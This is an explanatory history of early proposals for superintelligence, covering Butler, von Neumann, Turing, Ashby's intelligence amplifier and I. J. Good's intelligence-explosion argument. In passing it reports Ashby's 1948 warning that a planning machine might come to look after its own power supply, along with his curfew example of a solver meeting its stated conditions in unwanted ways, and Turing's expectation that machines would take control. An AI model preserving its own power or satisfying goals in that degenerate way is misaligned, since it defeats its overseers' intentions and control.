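# Early proposals to build superintelligence, and how "singularity" gave way to "intelligence explosion"

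## What was proposed, and the words for it

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. From the 1950s to about 2000, a few scientists and writers argued that people should build one deliberately, or that nobody could stop its arrival and people should steer it. In the 1990s, people usually called its arrival "the Singularity". Writers on the dangers of AI have since mostly returned to an older phrase, "intelligence explosion", coined by the British statistician I. J. Good.

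Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, his term for a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reprinted the remark in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

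### Possible, coming, desirable

Discussions of superhuman machines often conflate three claims: that such machines are possible, that they are coming, and that people should build them. Only the last is advocacy, and an argument for one claim may not support the other two.

The usual argument that superintelligence is possible starts from Alan Turing's work on computation in the 1930s. Turing described an idealised computer, now known as a Turing machine, and the Church–Turing hypothesis holds that it can compute anything that any algorithm can compute. Barrat explains that a computer can therefore process information as the brain does, if the brain works by steps that somebody could in principle write down as an algorithm. The argument depends heavily on that condition. It also supports only the possibility of machines equal to people, and needs a further premise to reach superintelligence,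 for instance that faster or larger hardware would enable such a machine to surpass people. It doesn't establish when this might happen or why anyone should start work on it.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) forecast when superhuman AI might arrive. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got an upper bound of roughly 10^17 operations per second for the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10^14, based on what the retina does. Bostrom then applied Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every twelve to eighteen months, and projected that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Allowing for the software as well, he thought there was a case for expecting superhuman AI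 within the first third of the twenty-first century. A reader could accept this forecast and still regard superhuman AI as a catastrophe to prevent.

Advocacy needs a value judgment that the world would be better, or at least safer, with the machine than without it. Some advocates based part of this judgment on the forecast. They reasoned that if the machine is coming whatever anyone does, careful people should build it before careless ones do. That argument depends on the machine being inevitable, so it gives no reason to build it to someone who thinks governments could stop the work. Good's change of mind shows that a person can accept the forecast without the value judgment. In 1998 he still believed the machines were coming, because he thought international competition would keep anyone from preventing their takeover, but he no longer believed this was good news.

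Luke Muehlhauser made part of the same distinction in a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, which he posted as lukeprog in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He left out work that dealt only with whether AI is possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper, or only with when it would arrive, such as Bostrom's. Because his subject was danger, he listed warnings and proposals together.

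### Superintelligence and intelligence explosion

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence is close to the one at the head of this section, and he specified that "practically every field" includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether the intellect runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. Bostrom noted, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Without that exclusion, one could say that superintelligence has existed for centuries, and there would be little point in proposing to build it.

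An intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement that follows if machines can design better machines, which design better ones in turn. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at designing machines, and the machines it designs should be even better designers.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at making further improvements. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, describes an intelligence explosion as this process carried all the way to superintelligence. But the process can also level off before then. Suppose a program's first round of changes adds 10 points to some score of its ability, the second adds 5, the third 2.5, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. Every round builds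 on the last, but the total gain never exceeds 20. Whether machine design would level off like this or lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and Good's argument does not settle that.

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, called hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual. Its speed is a separate question from whether an intelligence explosion will happen. According to AISafety.info, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff.

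### What a singularity is

The word "singularity" came to this subject from mathematics and physics, and it brought two different ideas with it.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation "veers off towards infinity", as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* puts it, and stops giving meaningful results. One example is x = 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and x grows without limit. At T, the formula divides by zero, so x has no value. The table sets T at 10 and compares this curve with an exponential that starts from the same value and doubles every 5 units of time.

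| Time t | 1/(10 − t) | Exponential, doubling every 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 9.99 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 10 | no value | 0.40 |

The exponential curve reaches about 105,000 by t = 100, but it has a finite value at every date, so exponential growth never produces a singularity. An exponential quantity always takes the same time to double. On the other curve, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within 10 units. Exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx, where k is a constant, while x = 1/(T − t) obeys dx/dt = x², so its growth rate per unit of x rises as x grows.

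Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois found almost exactly this curve in human population history. In 1960, he and two colleagues assumed that people who can communicate also cooperate, so that a larger population grows faster per head. They fitted the resulting equation to estimates reaching back to the time of Christ. The best fit was about 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until late 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* gave the most likely date for an infinite population as Friday, November 13, 2026, and added that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity. The population soon left the curve, as its growth rate began to fall in the late 1960s. If a formula for something real, including machine intelligence, reaches infinity at some date, it presumably stops applying before then.

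The other idea comes from black holes. In theoretical models, a black hole's whole mass is squeezed into a point where the equations for gravity give infinite values, so physicists call that point a singularity too. Writers on technology mostly borrowed the idea that outsiders cannot see into a black hole. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the "knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre in a 1983 magazine column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes under *Singularity*. He meant that people living before that event cannot see what will come after it. Strictly, it is the event horizon, a surface surrounding the singularity, that limits what an outside observer can see, but the looser use of "singularity" persisted.

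Vinge's "technological singularity" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which he thought prediction fails. But "singularity" alone can mean either of the two borrowed ideas, extremely fast change or unpredictability, and neither implies the other. Technical progress could become extremely fast and stay intelligible, and a mind that nobody can predict could arrive after a century of slow, orderly progress. As early as 1989, in a story also in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Marc Stiegler explained Singularity as a time when change comes too fast for people to keep up, and his explanation did not mention greater minds.

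### Three forerunners

Samuel Butler, John von Neumann and Turing each came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion before Good named it. None of them proposed building a superhuman machine, and Butler opposed building one.

Butler, later known as a novelist, was living in New Zealand when he sent "Darwin Among the Machines" to the Christchurch *Press* in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. The letter, which is included in his *Canterbury Pieces*, applied Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler wrote that machines descend from the lever as animals descend from simple ancestors, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. The watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive them to extinction. People were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves,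 which would serve machines as intellect had served humanity. Eventually, he predicted, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He nevertheless called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone thought this impossible, that proved people's servitude had already begun.

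It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. In July 1865 the same newspaper printed another piece in which he corrected "a previous correspondent", who was himself. He now described machines as extra limbs of the human body, with each invention enlarging the person who used it. The first piece resembles later forecasts that machines will replace people, and the second resembles intelligence amplification, the programme of raising people's own problem-solving power instead of building an independent mind. In both pieces people do all the designing and the machines don't improve themselves, so neither describes an intelligence explosion.

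Von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, discussed how a machine could build one more complex than itself in a lecture at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He was puzzled by two observations that seemed to conflict. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and in general an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus rules for putting it together, so one would expect every generation to be simpler than its parent. Yet today's organisms descend from far simpler ones. Von Neumann proposed that below some minimum number of parts, automata can only make automata less complex than themselves. Above it, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", and each automaton can produce others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but said that he had no good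 estimate.

Muehlhauser judges that this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It did, but two gaps remain. Von Neumann was speaking of "complication", by which he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things. He admitted that he could neither define nor measure it, and he did not equate it with intelligence. Nor does "explosive" here imply speed. His example of a process above the threshold was biological evolution, which took billions of years. The lecture is an attempt to explain how reproduction can lead upwards at all, and it contains no advice about what anyone should construct. (Von Neumann also spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, in a conversation that his friend Stanislaw Ulam recorded, though Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought that he had ordinary technical progress in mind.)

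In a 1951 talk, Turing asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility, and considered the consequences. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. It would probably not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect them to take control. Here he cited *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reworked his letter. In a BBC broadcast the same year, Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

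Scholars disagree about how much of this was a joke, and some think Turing rather liked the prospect of machines humbling the intellectuals of his day. He certainly wanted machines that could learn and think. In these talks he expected them to take over if the work succeeded, but he did not offer that as a reason for doing it.

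## Ross Ashby's intelligence amplifier, 1956

Unlike Butler, von Neumann and Turing, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed that people should build machines more intelligent than themselves. Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published the proposal as *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) in a collection of papers on automata. He wrote that such machines were possible "in the sense that their building can start today" and that their builders needed only average intelligence.

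Ashby wanted to amplify intelligence because he thought that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding" and that it was getting out of hand. He did not expect a new Napoleon or Archimedes to rescue it, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared modern thinkers to Roman engineers, who might have considered breeding stronger slaves when they needed the steam engine. A workman in the 1950s could command a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000 to 1, would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure means little, since IQ only measures how someone compares with other people. The steam engine matters more to the argument, because Ashby took from it a method for getting more out of a machine than its operator puts in.

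The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to Ashby, who also used it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, another 1956 work, as History of Information notes. Later writers, including Vinge, applied it to people who think better with a computer's help. Ashby's amplifier is closer to an independent problem-solver than to an aid for human thought. People build it and tell it what they want, and it then finds the solution without them.

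### Problem-solving as selection

Ashby asked where the answers to people's problems can be found, without trying to say what intelligence really is. His answer was that any random sequence contains them all if it is long enough. For example, an equation of 13 symbols, such as cos²x + sin²x = 1, is one of 50^13 possible strings if each symbol can be any of 50 signs. That is about 2^73 strings, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby treated each left or right turn that an air molecule makes after a collision as one binary digit. By this count, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation's code more than a hundred thousand times a second.

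Ashby argued that a random process can produce every true equation, but it will produce every false one too. A child who doodles equations at random becomes a mathematician by learning not to write the wrong ones, which makes the child "not more but less productive". Ashby thought genius also lay in selecting ideas, since even a kaleidoscope can produce new ideas in any quantity. He treated solving a problem as selecting an answer from the possibilities, so a machine would need only a random source and a device to make the selection.

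Ashby argued that a designer can use a little selection to set up a device that does much more of it. He was answering the objection that the device can select only what its designer built it to select, so it can do no more than the designer could. He said medieval engineers could have made the same argument about power, since no machine of levers and pulleys gives out more work than a person puts in. Yet one stoker can drive a whole factory, because the stoker's effort goes into lifting coal, and the burning coal supplies the main power.

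Ashby gave the example of telephoning a plumber. He knows of two, Brown and Green, and choosing Green is a selection of log₂ 2, or one bit. His secretary then has to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Ashby's one-bit selection has led to one of about 15.6 bits because his secretary selected the same plumber from a much larger set.

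The example works because somebody has already compiled a directory. A machine facing an unsolved problem has no directory and must get the missing information by trying things and noting what happens. Ashby had made this point about chess machines in 1952. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter in Roger Conant's 1981 collection of Ashby's papers, sums up his view that the true designer of a learning machine is its human designer together with the environment that sends it information. This answers the objection in principle, but it also means that the amplifier's "fuel" is trial and error, which takes time.

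### Selection by equilibrium

To make the selection automatic, Ashby connected two systems, X and S. X is the system with the problem, such as a national economy, and S is the solver. One channel carries information about X to S, and another carries the effects of S back to X.

The designer builds a system, S, that comes to rest only when the information it receives shows that another system, X, meets certain conditions. Until then, S keeps disturbing X with random changes, which it could draw from a noisy vacuum tube. The two systems can rest together only if each is at rest separately, so S in effect has a veto over any resting state of X that fails the conditions. When X reaches a state that meets them and can last, S stops, the combined system stays where it is, and the machine has thereby selected a state that meets the designer's conditions.

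Ashby stated this as a theorem in the language of set theory. If the combined system settles into a state that no longer changes, that state meets the conditions. The proof is short. S changes at every step while the conditions are unmet, so no state that fails them can be permanent. But the theorem doesn't show that the system will settle. If no possible economy meets the conditions, the solver will go on disturbing the economy for ever.

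Ashby already had a small working example, the homeostat, which he had built at Barnwood House, a mental hospital near Gloucester. In an article for Radio Science (1949), he described its four connected units. Each has a pivoted magnet that moves in response to incoming currents, and the magnet's position controls the current the unit sends to the others. Depending on the pattern of connections, the magnets either settle at the centre or swing away from it. When a magnet swings too far, a relay moves a 25-position switch, which changes how that unit responds to its inputs. He took the switch values from a table of random numbers. The four switches allow 25^4, or 390,625, combinations, and the machine steps through them until it reaches one that holds all four magnets at the centre.

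Ashby's colleagues tried to defeat the homeostat by reversing a connection, turning a magnet round, putting bars across the troughs in which the magnets' wires moved, and tying two magnets together with a glass fibre. Each time, the machine found new settings that worked. Ashby had foreseen none of these solutions in detail, which was what he wanted to demonstrate. He admitted that the machine's main fault was that it had to erase an old adaptation to make room for a new one, and he compared it to a child who could learn two times three only by forgetting two times two.

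The press was excited and a little doubtful. In December 1948 the *Daily Herald* put the homeostat on its front page under the headline "The Clicking Brain Is Cleverer Than Man's" (quoted in Andrew Pickering, *The Cybernetic Brain*, 2010). *Time*'s Science column reported Ashby's claim that the homeostat really thinks, at least in the sense that it acts on its own when its situation changes, and remarked that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower do so too. Ashby replied that his machine adjusts itself to a greater variety of circumstances. It did, but the variety was still very small. The homeostat shows that selection by equilibrium works when a suitable combination can be found among a moderate number and each trial is quick and harmless.

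Ashby expected much more from the homeostat's successors. In the 1949 article he contrasted the homeostat with a "slave-brain", a computer that follows its designer's rules for judging chess positions. He predicted that such a computer's strategy would be no better than its designer's, and that its thousandth game would be no better than its first. An improved homeostat would need to be told only when it had made an illegal move and when a game had ended in mate. It would start with random moves, drop those that led to losses and eventually beat its designer.

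Ashby underestimated the slave-brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which relied largely on its designers' rules for judging positions, beat the world chess champion in 1997 because it could examine so many positions. He was more accurate about machines that learn. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves, knowing only the rules, and taught itself to play better than any person. But it learned by gradually adjusting a neural network, which is far more efficient than the homeostat's random switching.

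### How long the search takes

Ashby devoted the whole second half of the 1956 paper to the objection about efficiency. If a solution consists of n components, each with k possible values, there are k^n combinations to test. His example had 1,000 components with 100 values each, which gives 100^1000, or 10^2000, combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take about 3 × 10^1992 years. A device that made a trillion tests a second would still need about 3 × 10^1980 years, which is far too long to be useful. Hans Bremermann, whose work Ashby discussed in a 1968 paper, estimated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process only about 10^93 bits.

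If the solver can settle each component separately, however, it needs only k × n tests. In the example, that means 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day. The theoretical minimum is even lower, at log₂(10^2000), or about 6,644 yes-or-no answers, because each answer that rules out half of the remaining possibilities supplies one bit. The table adds two cases that Ashby did not calculate, in which components interact within small groups but the groups are independent of each other.

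| Method of search | Tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 10^2000 | 3 × 10^1992 years |
| Independent groups of five | 200 × 100^5 = 2 × 10^12 | 63,000 years |
| Independent groups of two | 500 × 100^2 = 5,000,000 | 58 days |
| Each component separately | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Halving the possibilities each time | 6,644 | under 2 hours |

Almost everything therefore depends on the structure of the problem. Ashby argued that real problems rarely come near the worst case, and gave several reasons.

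The solver can search a model instead of the thing itself. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Even with a model and a trillion tests a second, an exhaustive search would take too long, but without a model even the easiest search of an economy would be hopeless. If each test of a policy took a month, 100,000 tests would take more than 8,000 years, and people would have to live under each policy tested. The solver would have to work on a model, and its answer would be only as good as that model. Conant and Ashby later made models central to the theory of control, arguing in a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

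Constraints also reduce the number of possibilities to search. Four chair legs that could move independently would have 24 degrees of freedom in total, but as parts of one rigid chair they have 6. Every law of nature and every act of parliament likewise rules out some combinations.

Continuity helps too. Where a small change in a design makes only a small change in its performance, an aircraft designer can sample a few designs and move towards the best. Ashby thought that chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because it mostly lacks this property: moving a rook by one square can transform the value of a position. (He also used chess to illustrate the exponential objection, and made it look far worse than it is. He counted 6^10 possibilities at each of four steps, as if all ten of a player's men moved at once. If each player moves one man at a time and has about 60 moves to choose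 from, there are about 13 million sequences, which a machine testing a million a second could finish in 13 seconds.)

Prior knowledge narrows the search further. Ashby drew a grid of 144 squares, 40 of which were solutions. If the solutions are scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 tries on average to find one. If the searcher knows from experience that the solutions lie in certain quadrants, the average falls to about 2.4. It would take a very large number of reductions this small to bring 10^2000 down to a manageable number.

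Ashby relied most on what he called reducibility. A system is reducible if it seems to be one thing but includes a part that the rest does not affect, and completely reducible if its parts do not affect one another. A solver can then deal with the parts more or less separately. He thought social and economic systems often split into such parts for a time, because many of their variables stay constant for long stretches, and a constant variable passes no changes on to others. He found an encouraging precedent in Shannon's work on switching circuits. Shannon had calculated how many contacts a relay would need for a network to perform every possible function, and the number was absurdly high. But the functions engineers wanted were simpler than they looked, and relays turned out to be practical.

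The weakest part of Ashby's case is his argument that economies are reducible. He conceded that the question "has not yet been adequately explored", and he offered "reason to believe" it but no measurement of an economy. His own examples suggest otherwise. He imagined asking the solver for the best ratio of coal to oil production, the right yearly investment in heavy industry and the proper gap between skilled and unskilled wages. More heavy industry would need more coal and more skilled workers, so the answer to the second question changes the other two. As the table shows, groups of only five interacting components lengthen the search from a day to 63,000 years.

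Even when the components are independent, the solver can settle them one at a time only if it can tell when each is right. A thief can open a combination lock quickly if every dial clicks at its correct position, but not if the only signal is that the door opens. In Ashby's basic design, S receives only one signal, which shows whether X as a whole meets the conditions, so the fast search needs much more informative feedback than he had specified.

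Later work on his machines points the same way. Battle, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, simulated the homeostat inside a robot and found that it takes longer to stabilize as units are added. In a 1970 paper listed in Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999), Ashby and M. R. Gardner found that large systems connected at random suddenly become unstable once the connections pass a critical density. This suggests that Ashby's solver might find few resting states of any kind in a tightly connected society, but it does not settle whether the solver could steer one, because societies do not form at random. Ashby himself concluded cautiously in 1956 that the exponential figure alone did not discredit his method, and that it was "not impossible" that the method would succeed.

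### Choosing the conditions

If the search is fast enough, the solver finds a state that meets the conditions its designers set. Ashby gave an example of such conditions: fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. A pleasant country could meet these conditions, but so could one that conscripts the unemployed and keeps everyone else under curfew. S comes to rest at the first lasting state that meets them, whether or not the country is pleasant, and anything the designers left out can take any value.

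Ashby saw that people also make a selection when they state the conditions, and that its size depends on the other conditions they "might have named but did not". But he treated this as the easy part, since what people want is "often simple enough in aim". His design includes no check on whether the stated conditions capture what people want, and people might not notice a mistake in time. In the 1949 article he imagined a machine that takes in vast tables of statistics and issues instructions "rather meaningless to those who had to obey them". The instructions would nevertheless gradually resolve the world's political and economic difficulties.

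Ashby was not the only scientist with such hopes. The Grey River Argus article *Brain Thinks With 10,000 Cells* (1949) reports that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter told a Rotary meeting in Bristol that British scientists had discussed building a 10,000-cell "brain" to work out the economic and social problems of nations. He warned that an unscrupulous nation might use the machine's forecasts to seek world power.

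Ashby's 1956 proposal does not repeat a warning he had given in "Design for a Brain", the December 1948 article on which the *Radio Science* piece drew. There he wrote that a machine of the homeostat type would judge actions by how they affected it, not by how they benefited people. Its makers would train it to serve them, but if it developed beyond them, the training would eventually wear off. A machine in charge of social planning might then begin to look after its own power supply, and people might agree to lock its switches in the "on" position. He asked how this would end and suggested, in closing words that Pickering quotes, that "the simplest way to find out is to make the thing and see".

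The writer Dan Davies would keep a person where Ashby put S. In *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, he writes that the 1956 paper anticipates many of the problems of large language models, which produce candidate answers easily but need someone or something to tell good ones from bad. In *because i say so thats why*, he suggests returning to Ashby's term "intelligence amplification", because at some point a person has to decide whether the result is a success. He allows a possible exception for mathematical proofs, which a program can check.

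A human judge could reject the country under curfew even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But a person judging one candidate a minute, day and night, would need about ten weeks to get through even the 100,000 tests of Ashby's easiest search. Ashby automated the judging because he wanted answers to problems beyond human powers, and people may not recognise a good answer to some of those problems.

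His design also falls well short of an intelligence explosion. The homeostat changes its own wiring, but only among settings that its designer supplied, and it is no better at searching after a thousand adaptations than after one. The solver in the 1956 paper acts on the economy and doesn't change its own method. Ashby could have asked it to design a better amplifier, since his method was supposed to work on problems beyond its designer's powers, but he didn't suggest this. Good later built an argument on machines that design better machines.

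## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1998

Irving John Good asked what would happen if people set a machine to design a better one, a step Ashby had left out. Good was a Cambridge mathematician who spent part of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, describes him as the main statistician in teams that Turing and others led. According to Barrat, Good and Turing discussed intelligent machines there and played chess, which Good won. In his papers from 1959 onwards, Good consistently expected superhuman machines, but his views on what they would do to people varied much more.

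### An "explosion" at the end of a lecture

In December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory in New York State on the perceptron, an artificial neural network. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, wanted it to learn categories such as squares and circles without anyone programming the difference. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) thought little of Rosenblatt's theorems but liked the general aim. He ended by guessing that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the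 aim of serving human beings", though he did not say how.

An earlier passage in the lecture comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Good defined learning as a change that an organisation makes to its procedure because of experience, and that tends to improve the procedure. The organisation does "learning of type II" if it also improves its method of making those changes, and there can be higher types. Ashby's homeostat learned only in the first sense. Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the brain and did not connect it with his explosion.

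He also suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it approached some critical size. If so, the time between having no very good machines and having a great many would be very short. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This safety argument for starting early works only if the early programs are useful enough to change society gradually. Otherwise, they may just help people reach the critical size sooner.

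### The lizard and the baby Newton

Good (1962) returned to the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in an anthology of speculations he edited. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and that its ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times as much, but a "baby Newton" would then cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before.

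The step from lizard to Newton looks short because Good measured difficulty by evolutionary time. That is a poor measure, since evolution was not directed at producing mathematicians, and Good himself had called it "extremely wasteful and blind" in 1959. By 1965 he thought that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape, rather than a lizard.

In the 1962 essay, Good expected medicine to make major advances every month. He thought that eliminating disease would cause overpopulation and that efficient robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would need to compensate by giving good political and economic advice. In his view there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference,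 perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government". He did not explain why machines with rival owners would want to merge, or why the owners would let them.

Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. He expected it to be very expensive, because the human cortex has about ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each, but he thought it would be "cheap at the price". He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If there was one, he thought the best hope of an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to remove the ceiling.

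### Fifty-eight pages, mostly about neurons

Good's best-known argument takes up a single paragraph of his 1965 paper. The paper runs from page 31 to page 88 of its volume, and the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value fills about four of those pages. About forty pages, or roughly 70 per cent of the paper, deal with communication, recall, groups of neurons and meaning, including a twenty-page section on groups of neurons.

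The paper starts from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stay active together for about half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up and help determine the next thought. He used them to explain how the mathematician A. C. Aitken could recite hundreds of digits of pi. One digit isn't enough to identify the next, but traces of the last six may be. For example, traces of 415926 could lead to the 5 that follows.

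Good treated the meaning of a statement as its effect on later thoughts. Let p be the probability that an assembly becomes active next if the hearer learns that the statement is true, and q the probability if the hearer learns it is false. His first approximation to the statement's meaning is the set of values of log(p/q) for every assembly and every prior state of mind. If learning that the statement is true makes an assembly four times as likely to become active as learning that it is false, the value for that assembly is log 4, or minus log 4 for the statement's negation. He thought brains represent meanings because doing so saves space. If every proposition had a hundred wordings, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 associations to replace each association between two propositions.

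Good meant all this to help with the machine's construction, although he offered no blueprint. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to include a very large artificial neural network that would learn language through reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought its builders would not have to solve the philosophical problems of meaning first. He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks trained on language, but they do not use such transmitters. Good agreed with Ashby that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections. He thought a carelessly designed machine with 10^13 components might do as well as a well-designed one with 10^9.

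### The argument step by step

Good's paragraph is very compressed. With the steps it takes for granted written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine far surpasses people at it.
3. People managed to design this machine, so a better designer can design a better one.
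4. Each new machine is enough of an improvement to keep the next one coming at least as quickly.
5. Nothing outside the intellect, such as experiments, factories or money, sets the pace.
6. An intelligence explosion therefore follows, and human intelligence is soon far behind.

Few people would deny that designing machines is an intellectual activity, but the definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than the argument needs. A machine that could do little except design computers might start an explosion. If a machine were no better than people at designing computers, it might not start one, even if it surpassed them at everything else. The 1959 version is better here because it required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. It also avoids an oddity in the 1965 version, whose first premise already puts human intelligence far behind before the explosion starts.

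The fact that people designed a machine does not guarantee that a better designer could improve on it. If the builders take little care over the design but make the network enormous and educate it well, its intelligence will owe more to size and education than to their skill, and a more skilful designer might not add much. Good also wrote that the right settings for the network, and even the "design philosophy", would come from successive approximation using speculation, theory and experiment. The experiments are part of the design work, so a cleverer designer may need fewer of them but cannot do without them altogether.

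#### Gains from one machine to the next

Good's main argument for large gains is his reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. He concluded that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion.

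Good did not explain where the factor of two comes from. It resembles his earlier remark that a baby Newton would cost slightly more than an ordinary baby, and has the same weakness. Newton's brain was not an ordinary brain with extra parts, so his example does not show how much extra parts would help, or what intelligence beyond that of the cleverest people would be like.

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation and be "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can be too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make people top-heavy. Machines don't have that constraint, so if he was right, the limit on human brains is little evidence of a similar limit on machines. But in 1965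 he raised a similar doubt about the brain's shape. The cortex is only about two millimetres thick, and he thought this must have some advantage, since otherwise people would have thicker ones. He conjectured that assemblies might not even be possible in a much thicker cortex.

Improvements may also get harder to find. Suppose each machine does design work twice as fast as its predecessor, and the first redesign takes 12 months. The table shows how long later redesigns take, in months, if the work gets harder by a fixed factor each time.

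| Redesign | Each 1.5 times as hard as the last | Each twice as hard | Each three times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Third | 6.8 | 12 | 27 |
| Tenth | 0.9 | 12 | 461 |
| All ten together | 45 | 120 | 1,360 |

When each redesign is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the machines improve faster than the difficulty grows, and the time each redesign takes shrinks towards zero. When each is three times as hard, ten redesigns take 113 years. When each is twice as hard, growth is steadily exponential, and after ten years the machines design about a thousand times as fast as the first one did. People would be far behind in that case too, so Good's conclusion about human intelligence doesn't depend on an explosion. But he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, which happens only in the first case.

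#### What thinking faster cannot speed up

Now suppose that building each new machine takes six months, however fast its designer thinks. Even if each redesign is only 1.5 times as hard as the last, ten of them take 105 months instead of 45. Progress would still be very rapid, but the time between machines would never fall below six months.

Good was well aware of such obstacles to building the first machine. He expected experiments on neural networks to be "laborious and expensive", and thought even a modest share of the money might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He said much less about the obstacles that would remain once it was built. In a note at the end of the 1962 essay, the editor argued that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time, and gave psychical research as an example. A better example would have been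 a drug trial that must follow patients for ten years.

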